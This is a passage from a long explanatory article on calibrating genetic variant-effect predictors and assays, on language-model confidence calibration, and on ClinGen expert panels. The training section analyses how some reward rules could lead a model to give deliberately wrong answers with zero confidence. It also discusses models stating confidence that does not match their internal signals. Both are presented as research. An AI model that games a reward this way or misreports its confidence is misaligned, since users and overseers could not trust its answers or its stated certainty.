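This ratio is the factor by which the score multiplies the odds. The window matters because averaging all scores above a cut-off would let the very high ones make up for the borderline ones.

The last step converts the ratio to points. With a prior of 4.41%, evidence has to multiply the odds by 2.41 to earn 1 point, by 5.79 to earn 2 and by 33.5 to earn 4. These factors are larger than the 2.08, 4.33 and 18.7 used with a 10% prior, because a variant with a lower prior needs stronger evidence to reach a 90% probability. To allow for chance, Pejaver and colleagues also required the lower 95% confidence bound of the ratio to pass the threshold at that score and at every higher one.

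Suppose a calibration set has 6,000 pathogenic and 6,000 benign variants, and the window around a score of 0.80 contains 92 pathogenic and 8 benign ones. The ratio is (92/6,000) / (8/6,000), or 11.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.046 by 11.5 gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of 35%. The lower bound of the ratio is about 6.3, so the score gets 2 points. If the window held 88 pathogenic and 12 benign variants, the ratio would be 7.3, its lower bound would be about 4.4, and the score would get 1 point.

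A variant with a score of 0.80 has a 35% chance of being pathogenic. Simply counting the variants in that first window would give 92%, because half of the calibration set is pathogenic, compared with only about one in 23 variants in the population.

The choice of prior still affects how many points a score earns. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrated its own predictor in a similar way but assumed a 10% prior. A score that multiplies the odds by 5 would earn 2 points on its scale and 1 point on the scale of Pejaver and colleagues.

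### What replaced the cap

Pejaver and colleagues calibrated 13 predictors. Four of them, BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4, could provide up to 4 points towards pathogenic and at least 2 towards benign. The thresholds largely held up on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar during the following year. ClinGen's new recommendation was to use one predictor, chosen before seeing any scores. A laboratory that tries several and keeps the most striking result is likely to overstate the evidence.

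At least one developer of each of the four recommended predictors co-wrote the paper. This is not a reason to reject the results, because the data and code are public and the procedure is the same for every predictor. But it does make it more valuable to calibrate outsiders' tools by the same method.

Some geneticists worried that the change would give laboratories too much strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked 300 people with rare diseases and found that each had between zero and four variants with a 4-point score, with a median of one.

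Pejaver and colleagues did not limit combining a 4-point software score with the 2 points for absence from population databases, so a variant could be classified as "likely pathogenic" on rarity and software alone. The draft SVC v4.0 prevents this because rarity no longer earns points by itself.

### Three newer predictors

*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method and data to AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY_R, which use more recent machine-learning techniques. It also added a 3-point level, anticipating the new standards. Lower ESM1b scores indicate that a variant is more likely to be pathogenic.

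| Predictor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.932 or higher |
| AlphaMissense | 0.170 to 0.791 | 0.792 to 0.905 | 0.906 to 0.971 | 0.972 to 0.989 | 0.990 or higher |
| ESM1b | −6.4 to −10.6 | −10.7 to −12.1 | −12.2 to −13.9 | −14.0 to −23.9 | −24.0 or lower |
| VARITY_R | 0.252 to 0.674 | 0.675 to 0.841 | 0.842 to 0.914 | 0.915 to 0.964 | 0.965 or higher |

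AlphaMissense's developers suggested a cut-off of 0.564 for "likely pathogenic", and ESM1b's developers suggested −7.5. Both cut-offs fall in the range assigned no points. The AlphaMissense team announced that 32% of all missense variants were likely pathogenic, but Bergquist and colleagues point out that clinical laboratories use the term differently.

The new predictors were at best modestly better than the old ones. When Bergquist and colleagues tested them on the later ClinVar variants, every points interval they could check carried at least the expected weight. They could not check ESM1b's 4-point interval because no variant in the test scored low enough. AlphaMissense gave at least 1 point to 12.5% of the rare missense variants in the population data, and REVEL to 13.3%. If 4.41% of those variants are pathogenic, at least about two-thirds of the ones that received points are not. This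 is consistent with the calibration, since a 1-point score by itself only raises the probability of pathogenicity to between 10% and 21%.

They also tried a fourth predictor, EVE, but decided not to recommend it. EVE had no scores for about half of the benign variants, and the genes without scores had a different mix of pathogenic and benign variants, so its apparent thresholds might not hold elsewhere.

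### One threshold for thousands of genes

Pejaver and colleagues pooled variants from all disease genes because most genes have too few known variants to calibrate separately. Pooling assumes that a given score means the same thing in every gene. Tejura, Fayer and colleagues tested this assumption for REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 genes (*Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance*, 2024).

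Fayer (2025), in *Using genomic technology to transform how genetics is used to diagnose*, reports that 397 of the 1,534 classified variants (26%) in REVEL's 1-point interval were benign in the pooled data. In *BRCA1*, 31 of 82 (38%) were benign, so the pooled threshold overstates the evidence in that gene. In *MSH2*, a gene linked to bowel cancer, most of the variants in this interval were benign, and a score that earns a point towards pathogenic should count towards benign. In *ENG*, by contrast, some scores in the benign range suggest that a variant is pathogenic.

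Only about 10% of the intervals had enough known variants to test, and about 70% of those contained more errors than the pooled calibration implied. The 70% figure probably exaggerates the problem. For REVEL's 2-point interval, one misplaced variant was enough to fail a gene but passing required at least 15 variants, so genes with few known variants could fail but not pass. The results for *BRCA1* and *MSH2*, which have many known variants, are more convincing. They also matter to many patients, as do the results for 78 genes in which a finding can change treatment, where about half of the testable REVEL intervals failed.

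The obvious remedy is to calibrate each gene separately. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) manages this for 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease. It also estimates a separate prior for each gene, with values from almost 0 to 32%. In *MSH2*, REVEL's points had the right direction for 93% of known variants, up from 53%.

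For another 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues pooled protein domains, the structural units that recur in different proteins, if their scores had similar distributions. With REVEL, more benign variants then received points towards benign, but the share of pathogenic variants that received points towards pathogenic fell by 11 percentage points. On variants that experts had classified without using predictors, domain pooling did about as well as the genome-wide thresholds, and was more accurate in 7 of 14 genes. Separate calibration is therefore well supported for genes with enough known variants, but for the other 97% of disease genes, nothing is clearly better than the genome-wide thresholds yet.

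### Laboratory assays have to pass the same test

Laboratories can also measure what a variant does to a protein or a living cell. The 2015 standards counted results from a "well-established" assay as strong evidence but did not define that term. Under *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019), an assay now counts as evidence only after someone has validated it.

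An evaluator first establishes how the gene causes disease, for example through too little of a protein or an overactive one. The evaluator then decides which kinds of assay reflect that mechanism and checks how a specific assay performs on known pathogenic and benign variants before applying its result to a new variant. An assay tested on 10 or fewer known variants can earn 1 point. With at least 11 it can earn 2, and a formal calculation of the odds can justify more. Brnich and colleagues arrived at 11 by adding one imaginary misclassified variant to each set, because a perfect record on a handful of variants would otherwise imply infinite odds.

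They also specify that laboratories must have classified the known variants without using functional data. Otherwise the assay could be checked against its own earlier results.

Newer assays can test thousands of variants in one experiment. Two teams separately introduced every possible single-letter change into an important region of *BRCA2*, one in human cells and the other in mouse stem cells, and measured how well the cells survived. *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification* (Hu, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 6,383 variants that both teams had measured. The results conflicted for 1,041 (16.3%), even though each assay had performed well on known variants.

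Hu and colleagues combined the raw measurements in a single statistical model. Its results matched the established classification for all but one of 158 known variants. With the combined results, they could classify 92.8% of the 6,383 variants as pathogenic or benign (including the "likely" tiers), compared with 12.2% without any assay data. Patient data also supported the results, since the odds of carrying a missense variant with a strongly abnormal result were 5.5 times as high in women with breast cancer as in women without cancer.

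The assay could contribute no more than 4 points, so 242 of the 964 variants with strongly abnormal results stayed uncertain for lack of other evidence. The model's prior of 20% came from AlphaMissense, so a predictor influenced the weight of supposedly separate evidence. The effect was small here, since 99.5% of the results stayed in the same category when Hu and colleagues used a prior of 10% instead.

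Combining assays with gene-specific calibration of predictors could resolve many more uncertain variants. *Systematic Evaluation of Functional and Computational Evidence for Large-Scale Resolution* (2026) used this approach in 40 genes and resolved about 75% of 16,115 such variants, with errors on fewer than 1% of known ones.

### When the test repeats the training

A predictor can look accurate because its test set includes variants it was trained on. When *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* left training variants in the test set for seven predictors, all seven appeared to improve and their ranking changed, so a laboratory could have chosen the wrong one.

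Removing those variants isn't always enough. If nearly all the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a predictor can do well by recognising the gene and ignoring the variant. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* tests for this by using genes that have both pathogenic and benign variants. *From conservation scores to language models* describes a stricter solution, grouping similar proteins and keeping each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found a related problem in large AI models, whose reported accuracy was too high because pathogenic variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others.

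These checks require knowing what data the developers used to train their software. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, which compares predictors for the invented patient's disease, could not fully check REVEL and several others because some of their training data came from a licensed database or was otherwise unavailable.

A harder problem is that laboratories use predictors to classify variants and submit the results to ClinVar, where the next calibration study picks them up as known variants. A predictor then gets credit for matching labels it helped produce. Chen and colleagues could avoid this for some variants because ClinGen's expert panels record each piece of evidence separately, so they could remove the predictor's contribution and recalculate the label. To help avoid the same problem, Pejaver and colleagues asked laboratories to record the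 predictor's version and raw score in ClinVar.

### A rule for AI confidence scores

An AI developer could give confidence scores no weight until someone outside the development team has calibrated them against known answers in the subject where people will use them. Tejura told the Brotman Baty Institute that the output of genetic predictors "must be tested against control variants and adjusted as needed."

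An AI system's calibration can vary by subject, just as prediction software's can vary by gene. Suppose a system marks 1,000 answers "90%" and 900 of them are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 100 of those answers concern drug interactions and only 60 of them are right, a pharmacist should read "90%" as 60%. The overall figure doesn't show this because 840 of the other 900 answers are right.

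Calibration would be harder to maintain for an AI system than for a variant predictor. REVEL's score for a variant stays the same until someone releases a new version, and researchers can list every missense variant it will ever have to score. Developers replace AI models often, so each new model would need a fresh calibration, and nobody can list in advance all the questions users will ask. Public test questions also end up in training data, and the developer may not disclose what that data includes. An outside evaluator would do better with questions written after the training data was collected, much as Pejaver and colleagues tested their thresholds on variants that entered ClinVar later.

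Users most need a reliable confidence score in specialised subjects, which are also likely to have the fewest checked answers. Geneticists have not solved this problem for most genes. An AI developer could at least follow Brnich and colleagues by having the system give no percentage in a subject until there are enough checked answers to support one.

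## How language models state confidence, and how well it matches their accuracy

Unlike a variant-effect predictor, which outputs a score for every variant it assesses, a language model outputs text, so anyone who wants a confidence score has to choose how to get one. The three common choices are the probability the model computed for the words of its answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, and the confidence level the model writes when asked. Each measures something different, so they can differ widely for the same answer.

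### Where the number comes from

Language models process text in fragments called *tokens*. Suppose a model is answering a multiple-choice question and computes probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% for A, B, C and D as the next token. It answers A, with a *token probability* of 70%. This measures how strongly the model favours A over the other options.

Token probability is harder to use when the answer is longer than one letter. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and found the result far too high. Their model wrote out its reasoning first, which had already determined the answer, so the answer's tokens were nearly certain. Many commercial models also don't show token probabilities to users.

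Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, each model answered a question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If eight of the ten answers are B, the confidence in B is 80%. This measures how stable the answer is, so a model that has thoroughly learned a false fact will repeat it ten times and score 100%. Ten answers also take about ten times as much computing as one.

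*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten repeated answers. But the score counted how many of those answers matched the answer key, which nobody has when asking a real question, so the result is not evidence that agreement among answers works this well in use.

Verbalized confidence is the easiest kind to get because any model that can follow an instruction can give it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) instead showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

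Asking a model for its confidence can change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* found that the prompt asking for a stated confidence and the prompt used to measure token probabilities produced the same answer on only 73% of questions in African languages. A fair comparison of the two kinds of confidence therefore has to check each against the answers from its own prompt.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

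The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and weights each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

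The *Brier score* doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *C* and the outcome *Z* (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

Brier score = average of (*C* − *Z*)².

Lower is better for both. The three imaginary models from the first section show how the measures differ. Model B, which gave 99% confidence to its six right answers and 90% to its four wrong ones, has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.37. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.90²) / 10, or about 0.32.

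| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 99% for six, 90% for four | 6 of 6, 0 of 4 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| C | 80% for five, 40% for five | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 |

Models A and C both have a perfect ECE, but C has the better Brier score because its confidence also partly separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so you can't tell from a low score which of the two is good. The score also depends on accuracy, so a model that gets nearly everything right and reports high confidence will have a low Brier score.

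The ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. If all of Model B's answers go into a single group for 90–100%, its ECE falls slightly to 0.354, because slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten groups of equal width, while *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* used 15 groups with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

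### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, has 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that they stay out of training data. A quarter are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. The third group asks for a particular word in a well-known book, and the last asks about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

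Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table gives some of the results.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
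| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The evidence is weak for the paper's main claim, that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and the differences in ECE among the top models are about as large as the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro better illustrate that similarly accurate models can differ in calibration, since their accuracy was almost equal but Gemini 2.5 Pro had twice the calibration error.

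Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, even though they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

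On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. Perhaps the wrong options hinted at the right answer, though they didn't help the volunteer, who got 28% right. Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 also scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141).

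A single volunteer is a weak human baseline, and results from 200 questions in four unusual categories may not predict how a model behaves on medical or legal questions. The three companies have since released newer models. Still, the study shows that some models can state fairly well-calibrated confidence levels without outside correction, and that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can do so.

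### What recalibration can repair

If a model's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, people can correct it from outside the model, much as geneticists convert a predictor's raw score into points. To do this, they collect questions with known answers, compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and fit a rule that converts stated confidence into expected accuracy. For Model B, replacing every "99%" with 100% and every "90%" with 0% would give a perfect score on those ten answers, but only testing on new questions could show whether the rule works more generally.

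Kumaran and colleagues corrected the confidence of four models on multiple-choice factual questions, using 1,000 questions to fit the correction and another 1,000 to test the models. For token probabilities they used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The best constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek's model. If there were only two options, a probability of 99% would become about 75% for GPT-4o and about 54% for DeepSeek's model.

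Verbalized confidence was adjusted with isotonic calibration, which replaces each stated level with the accuracy found at that level, without reversing the order of any two levels.

| Model | ECE, verbalized: raw → recalibrated | ECE, token probability: raw → recalibrated | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 → 0.018 | 0.388 → 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
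| GPT-4o | 0.266 → 0.001 | 0.257 → 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 → 0.032 | 0.242 → 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 → 0.005 | 0.290 → 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The paper compares errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for verbalized confidence with errors of 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability, but only the token-probability figures were recalibrated. Before recalibration, token probability had a higher error than verbalized confidence in three of the four models and about the same error in GPT-4o. After both were recalibrated, verbalized confidence had the lower error in all four.

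Verbalized confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while token probability was noticeably better. Recalibration can't remove this difference in discrimination, because it raises or lowers the confidence values without changing their order. After recalibration, GPT-4o's confidence had an ECE of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.55, which makes it close to a real example of Model A.

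### Sixteen African languages

The limits of recalibration matter most for people whose languages are rare in the training data. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tested seven openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in these languages as in English. Their confidence was also a much less reliable guide to which answers were wrong. The average AUROC for token probability was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English, and for verbalized confidence it was 0.54, compared with 0.71.

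The calibration error in African languages was about 0.43 for token probability and 0.56 for verbalized confidence, while in English the two errors were about equal. The models got fewer than half of the African-language questions right, so with an error of 0.56 they were almost certainly overconfident.

The study also calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, but a perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%. Recalibrating each language separately cut the calibration error for token probability from 0.43 to about 0.05, which would look like a solution if reported alone, but the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions.

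It is unclear why confidence is less informative in these languages. The models might be worse at judging their own answers there, or the questions might be harder for them. Confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English, where the AUROC fell to 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Among questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Machine translation into English closed about a quarter of the gap.

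Between the smallest and largest of the five Qwen2.5 models tested, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, so the gap between them widened.

Genetics has a similar inequality. People of non-European ancestry have more variants without a settled classification, but their reports label those variants "uncertain". One of these models, by contrast, may give a speaker of Wolof or Amharic a wrong answer with a high confidence figure, which is worse than giving no figure.

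### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honest numbers

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged. Another option is to train the model to state more accurate confidence levels. Developers often train models on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error gets the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the reward.

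Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *C* along with its answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = *Z* − (*C* − *Z*)².

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the penalty is (1 − *C*)², and otherwise it is *C*². The expected penalty is therefore

*p* × (1 − *C*)² + (1 − *p*) × *C*² = (*C* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*).

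The last term doesn't depend on *C*. The term (*C* − *p*)² is never negative, and it is zero only when *C* equals *p*, so the model gets the smallest expected penalty by stating the true probability. A penalty with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. If *p* is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *C* and *Z* instead of its square, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Training would then push the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

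There is another possible problem. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. To see whether this pays, subtract the expected penalty from the expected reward for correctness, which is *p*. The expected total is

*p*² − (*C* − *p*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *C* = *p*, the expected total score is *p*². A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, and the expected score rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

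The logarithmic score, another well-known proper scoring rule, fails here because its penalty can exceed the reward for being right. The penalty is −ln *C* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *C*) for a wrong one, and honest reporting still minimises its expected value. But suppose correctness and confidence have equal weight, and a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. More weight on correctness lowers this cut-off but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works for scoring rules with bounded penalties, given a suitable weight on correctness.

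They tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so low confidence was often justified. The table compares the original model with versions trained on each reward. The last two columns show averages for six other sets of questions.

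| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question used in training, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Unlike recalibration, it also improved discrimination. But on other kinds of question the ECE was 0.21, seven times as high. That is still less than half the error of the model rewarded only for right answers, but it is too high to treat the stated confidence as an accurate probability.

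The derivation describes an ideal learner, and a real model may learn something different. It also assumes that the grader assigning the reward can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the grader makes mistakes, the model may learn to predict the grader's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct.

### A model that rarely says "30%"

Training with a scoring rule can only correct confidence values that the model produces. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues asked three small reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before answering) for their confidence in ten answers to each problem in a large maths set. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, which is comparable to a laboratory hardly ever reporting a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones.

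During training, the model answers a question several times and shifts towards the answers that scored above average. If it states "30%" only once in a thousand answers, that number is almost never scored, so training rarely shifts the model towards it, even when 30% would have scored better. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 answers, the upper limit on the total signal is one-fiftieth of what it would be if the model stated 95% half the time.

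They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward from Damani and colleagues, but its confidence levels were still bunched together. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The results on discrimination are less clear than the paper suggests. The AUROC didn't rise during training, but on the separate maths tests it was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original. The reward therefore seems to have helped the model rank its answers, even though the model still gave few low confidence scores.

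Their remedy is an extra round of training beforehand, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%, so the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40% across the 50 attempts. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers, but learns the confidence from all of them.

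This preparation lowered the ECE after scoring-rule training from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions, and slightly raised accuracy. It also helped four other training methods. An error of 0.18 on unfamiliar material is still large, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on ConfidenceBench.

Cacioli accidentally ran into the same obstacle while training the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to state how often it would get a question right. The first attempt used only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence. The AUROC of the stated numbers fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli added the other questions, the AUROC rose to 0.77. The model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage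 points. The second attempt wasn't part of the registered plan, so it needs to be repeated, but it supports the idea that a model can't learn to state low confidence without examples of it.

### Missing information or a bad report?

When a model gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, it may have no internal signal that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The studies give some support to both explanations.

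Cacioli's small Gemma model contained information about its likely errors that its verbalized confidence didn't reflect. Before any extra training, that confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, compared with 0.70 for the spread of the model's token probabilities and 0.81 for a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained to predict errors from the language model's internal activity. This agrees with Tayebi Arasteh's finding on grades of medical evidence. It is also consistent with Damani and colleagues' experiment, in which scoring-rule training raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69.

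Kumaran and colleagues provide evidence that models act on such signals. They identified a pattern of activity in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones, then strengthened or weakened it as the model responded to new questions. The model declined to answer 7.0% of questions with the strongest boost and 66.5% with the strongest reduction. Verbalized confidence also helped predict which questions each of their four models would later decline, even after controlling for token probability. The stated number is therefore related to something that affects whether a model answers.

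But that internal signal was only loosely related to whether the answers were right. When the boosted model answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right. When the weakened model answered only the third it was most confident about, 59.2% were right, a small gain for declining so many questions. A probe for detecting the same model's errors had an AUROC of 0.59 at best, no better than the model's token probabilities. The much higher figure for the smaller Gemma came from open trivia questions instead of multiple-choice ones, so how much information a model contains about its own errors seems to depend heavily on the task.

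Researchers train a probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so it may partly learn which kinds of question the model tends to fail. The probe can still be useful for catching errors, but its success doesn't show that the model had assessed its own answer and then misreported the result.

Misreporting seems to be the larger problem for small models answering English trivia. In the African languages, where even token probability ranks answers poorly, the larger problem seems to be missing information. It is hard to tell which problem is larger for the strongest commercial models. Some state fairly good confidence numbers on ConfidenceBench, but the test used only what the models wrote, so it can't show how much better estimates from their internal activity could be.

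If a poorly calibrated model has internal information about whether its answers are right, a developer can train the model to state that information or use a probe to read it. Without that information, a recalibrated model can at best give every answer in that subject or language the same modest confidence, as a laboratory does when it labels a rare variant a "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) because nobody has studied it.

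## Expert review and what to do when reviewers disagree

In a genetics laboratory, a *curator* gathers the evidence on a variant and proposes a label, then the laboratory's director reviews the case and signs the report. For some genes, a ClinGen expert panel also reviews variants, and its label takes precedence in ClinVar.

### How an expert panel reaches a label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, reviewed the panels' working methods in 2018 and reported its findings in the *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data*. Curators don't have to be experts on the gene, but the panel trains them and checks their proficiency. A curator enters the evidence into ClinGen's software and decides which criteria it meets, and the software calculates a tentative label.

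Two blinded experts then review the curator's work. The full panel discusses the case if the experts disagree, if either has concerns about a criterion, or if they need help judging the strength of a laboratory assay. Alternatively, two curators assess the variant independently and the full panel reviews it directly. Every label needs at least a majority vote. Without a majority, the panel leaves the variant unclassified or chooses the more cautious label, so a panel split over "likely pathogenic" can settle on "uncertain significance". Researchers who supplied most of the data on a variant may give their opinion, but should not vote on it.

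The software keeps evidence separate from judgement. According to ClinGen's user manual, every curator can see the articles and data that others have entered, but only a curator's own group can see which criteria that curator considered met. A second group can therefore reuse the evidence the first group entered without copying its conclusion. An audit trail records who did what and when, and a curator who rejects the calculated label must give a reason.

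Panels also replace vague criteria with numbers. The 2015 standards count a variant being significantly more common in patients than in other people as strong evidence. For *MYH7*, a heart-muscle gene, the cardiomyopathy panel also accepts finding the variant in 15 patients, counting one per family. Finding it in six patients is moderate evidence, and finding it in two is supporting evidence.

The FDA summary includes this panel's record for one *MYH7* variant, p.Arg723Cys. The variant met seven criteria for pathogenicity, with evidence that included more than 20 patients. It also met one benign criterion, because five of the patients had another variant that might explain their disease. The panel still classified it as pathogenic, and its total on the 2020 points scale would be 16, far above the 10 needed. The panel explained that a second variant may simply make the disease more severe.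 This written explanation lets an outside reader challenge the panel's reasoning.

Gene-specific rules can differ a lot from the general ones. *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel* (Jacovas, Zelnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel modified 20 of the 28 criteria for seven immune-system genes. To test the new rules, two curators and then four experts independently reviewed each of 90 variants. They resolved 17 conflicts in ClinVar, while 14 variants remained uncertain.

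Expert review is slow. When researchers downloaded ClinGen's public repository for a 2026 study, it had 11,527 expert-classified variants, less than 0.3% of the more than 4 million in ClinVar. A poster at GeneMappers (2026) describes a breast-cancer panel with 440 high-priority variants to review. Applying the panel's rules had so far settled 142 variants whose classifications in ClinVar were conflicting or uncertain. Riggs counted another 36 panels in development in April 2026, but even with those, most variants will have only a laboratory's own review for years.

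### What the FDA requires

The FDA recognised ClinGen's expert classifications in December 2018. A company seeking approval for a genetic test can cite them as valid scientific evidence, sometimes without submitting more clinical data on the variant. Recognition is voluntary and covers only inherited variants with high penetrance.

The FDA's *Use of Public Human Genetic Variant Databases to Support Clinical Validity* (2018) calls for at least two trained people to evaluate each variant, or for another safeguard against one person's mistake. The database should publish its rules, test them on known variants, keep earlier versions of each classification, and avoid counting the same patient twice. It should also disclose conflicts of interest and plan how to preserve its data if it closes. A single piece of evidence is generally not enough for a definite label.

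The FDA recognised ClinGen's process for classifying variants but did not check every classification. It examined three panels closely and concluded that the results would hold for the others. *ClinGen Variant Curation Interface* reports that all ClinGen variant panels follow the recognised process. The FDA can spot-check classifications and withdraw recognition. Its guidance covers only databases that rely on "expert human evaluation" and excludes software that classifies variants.

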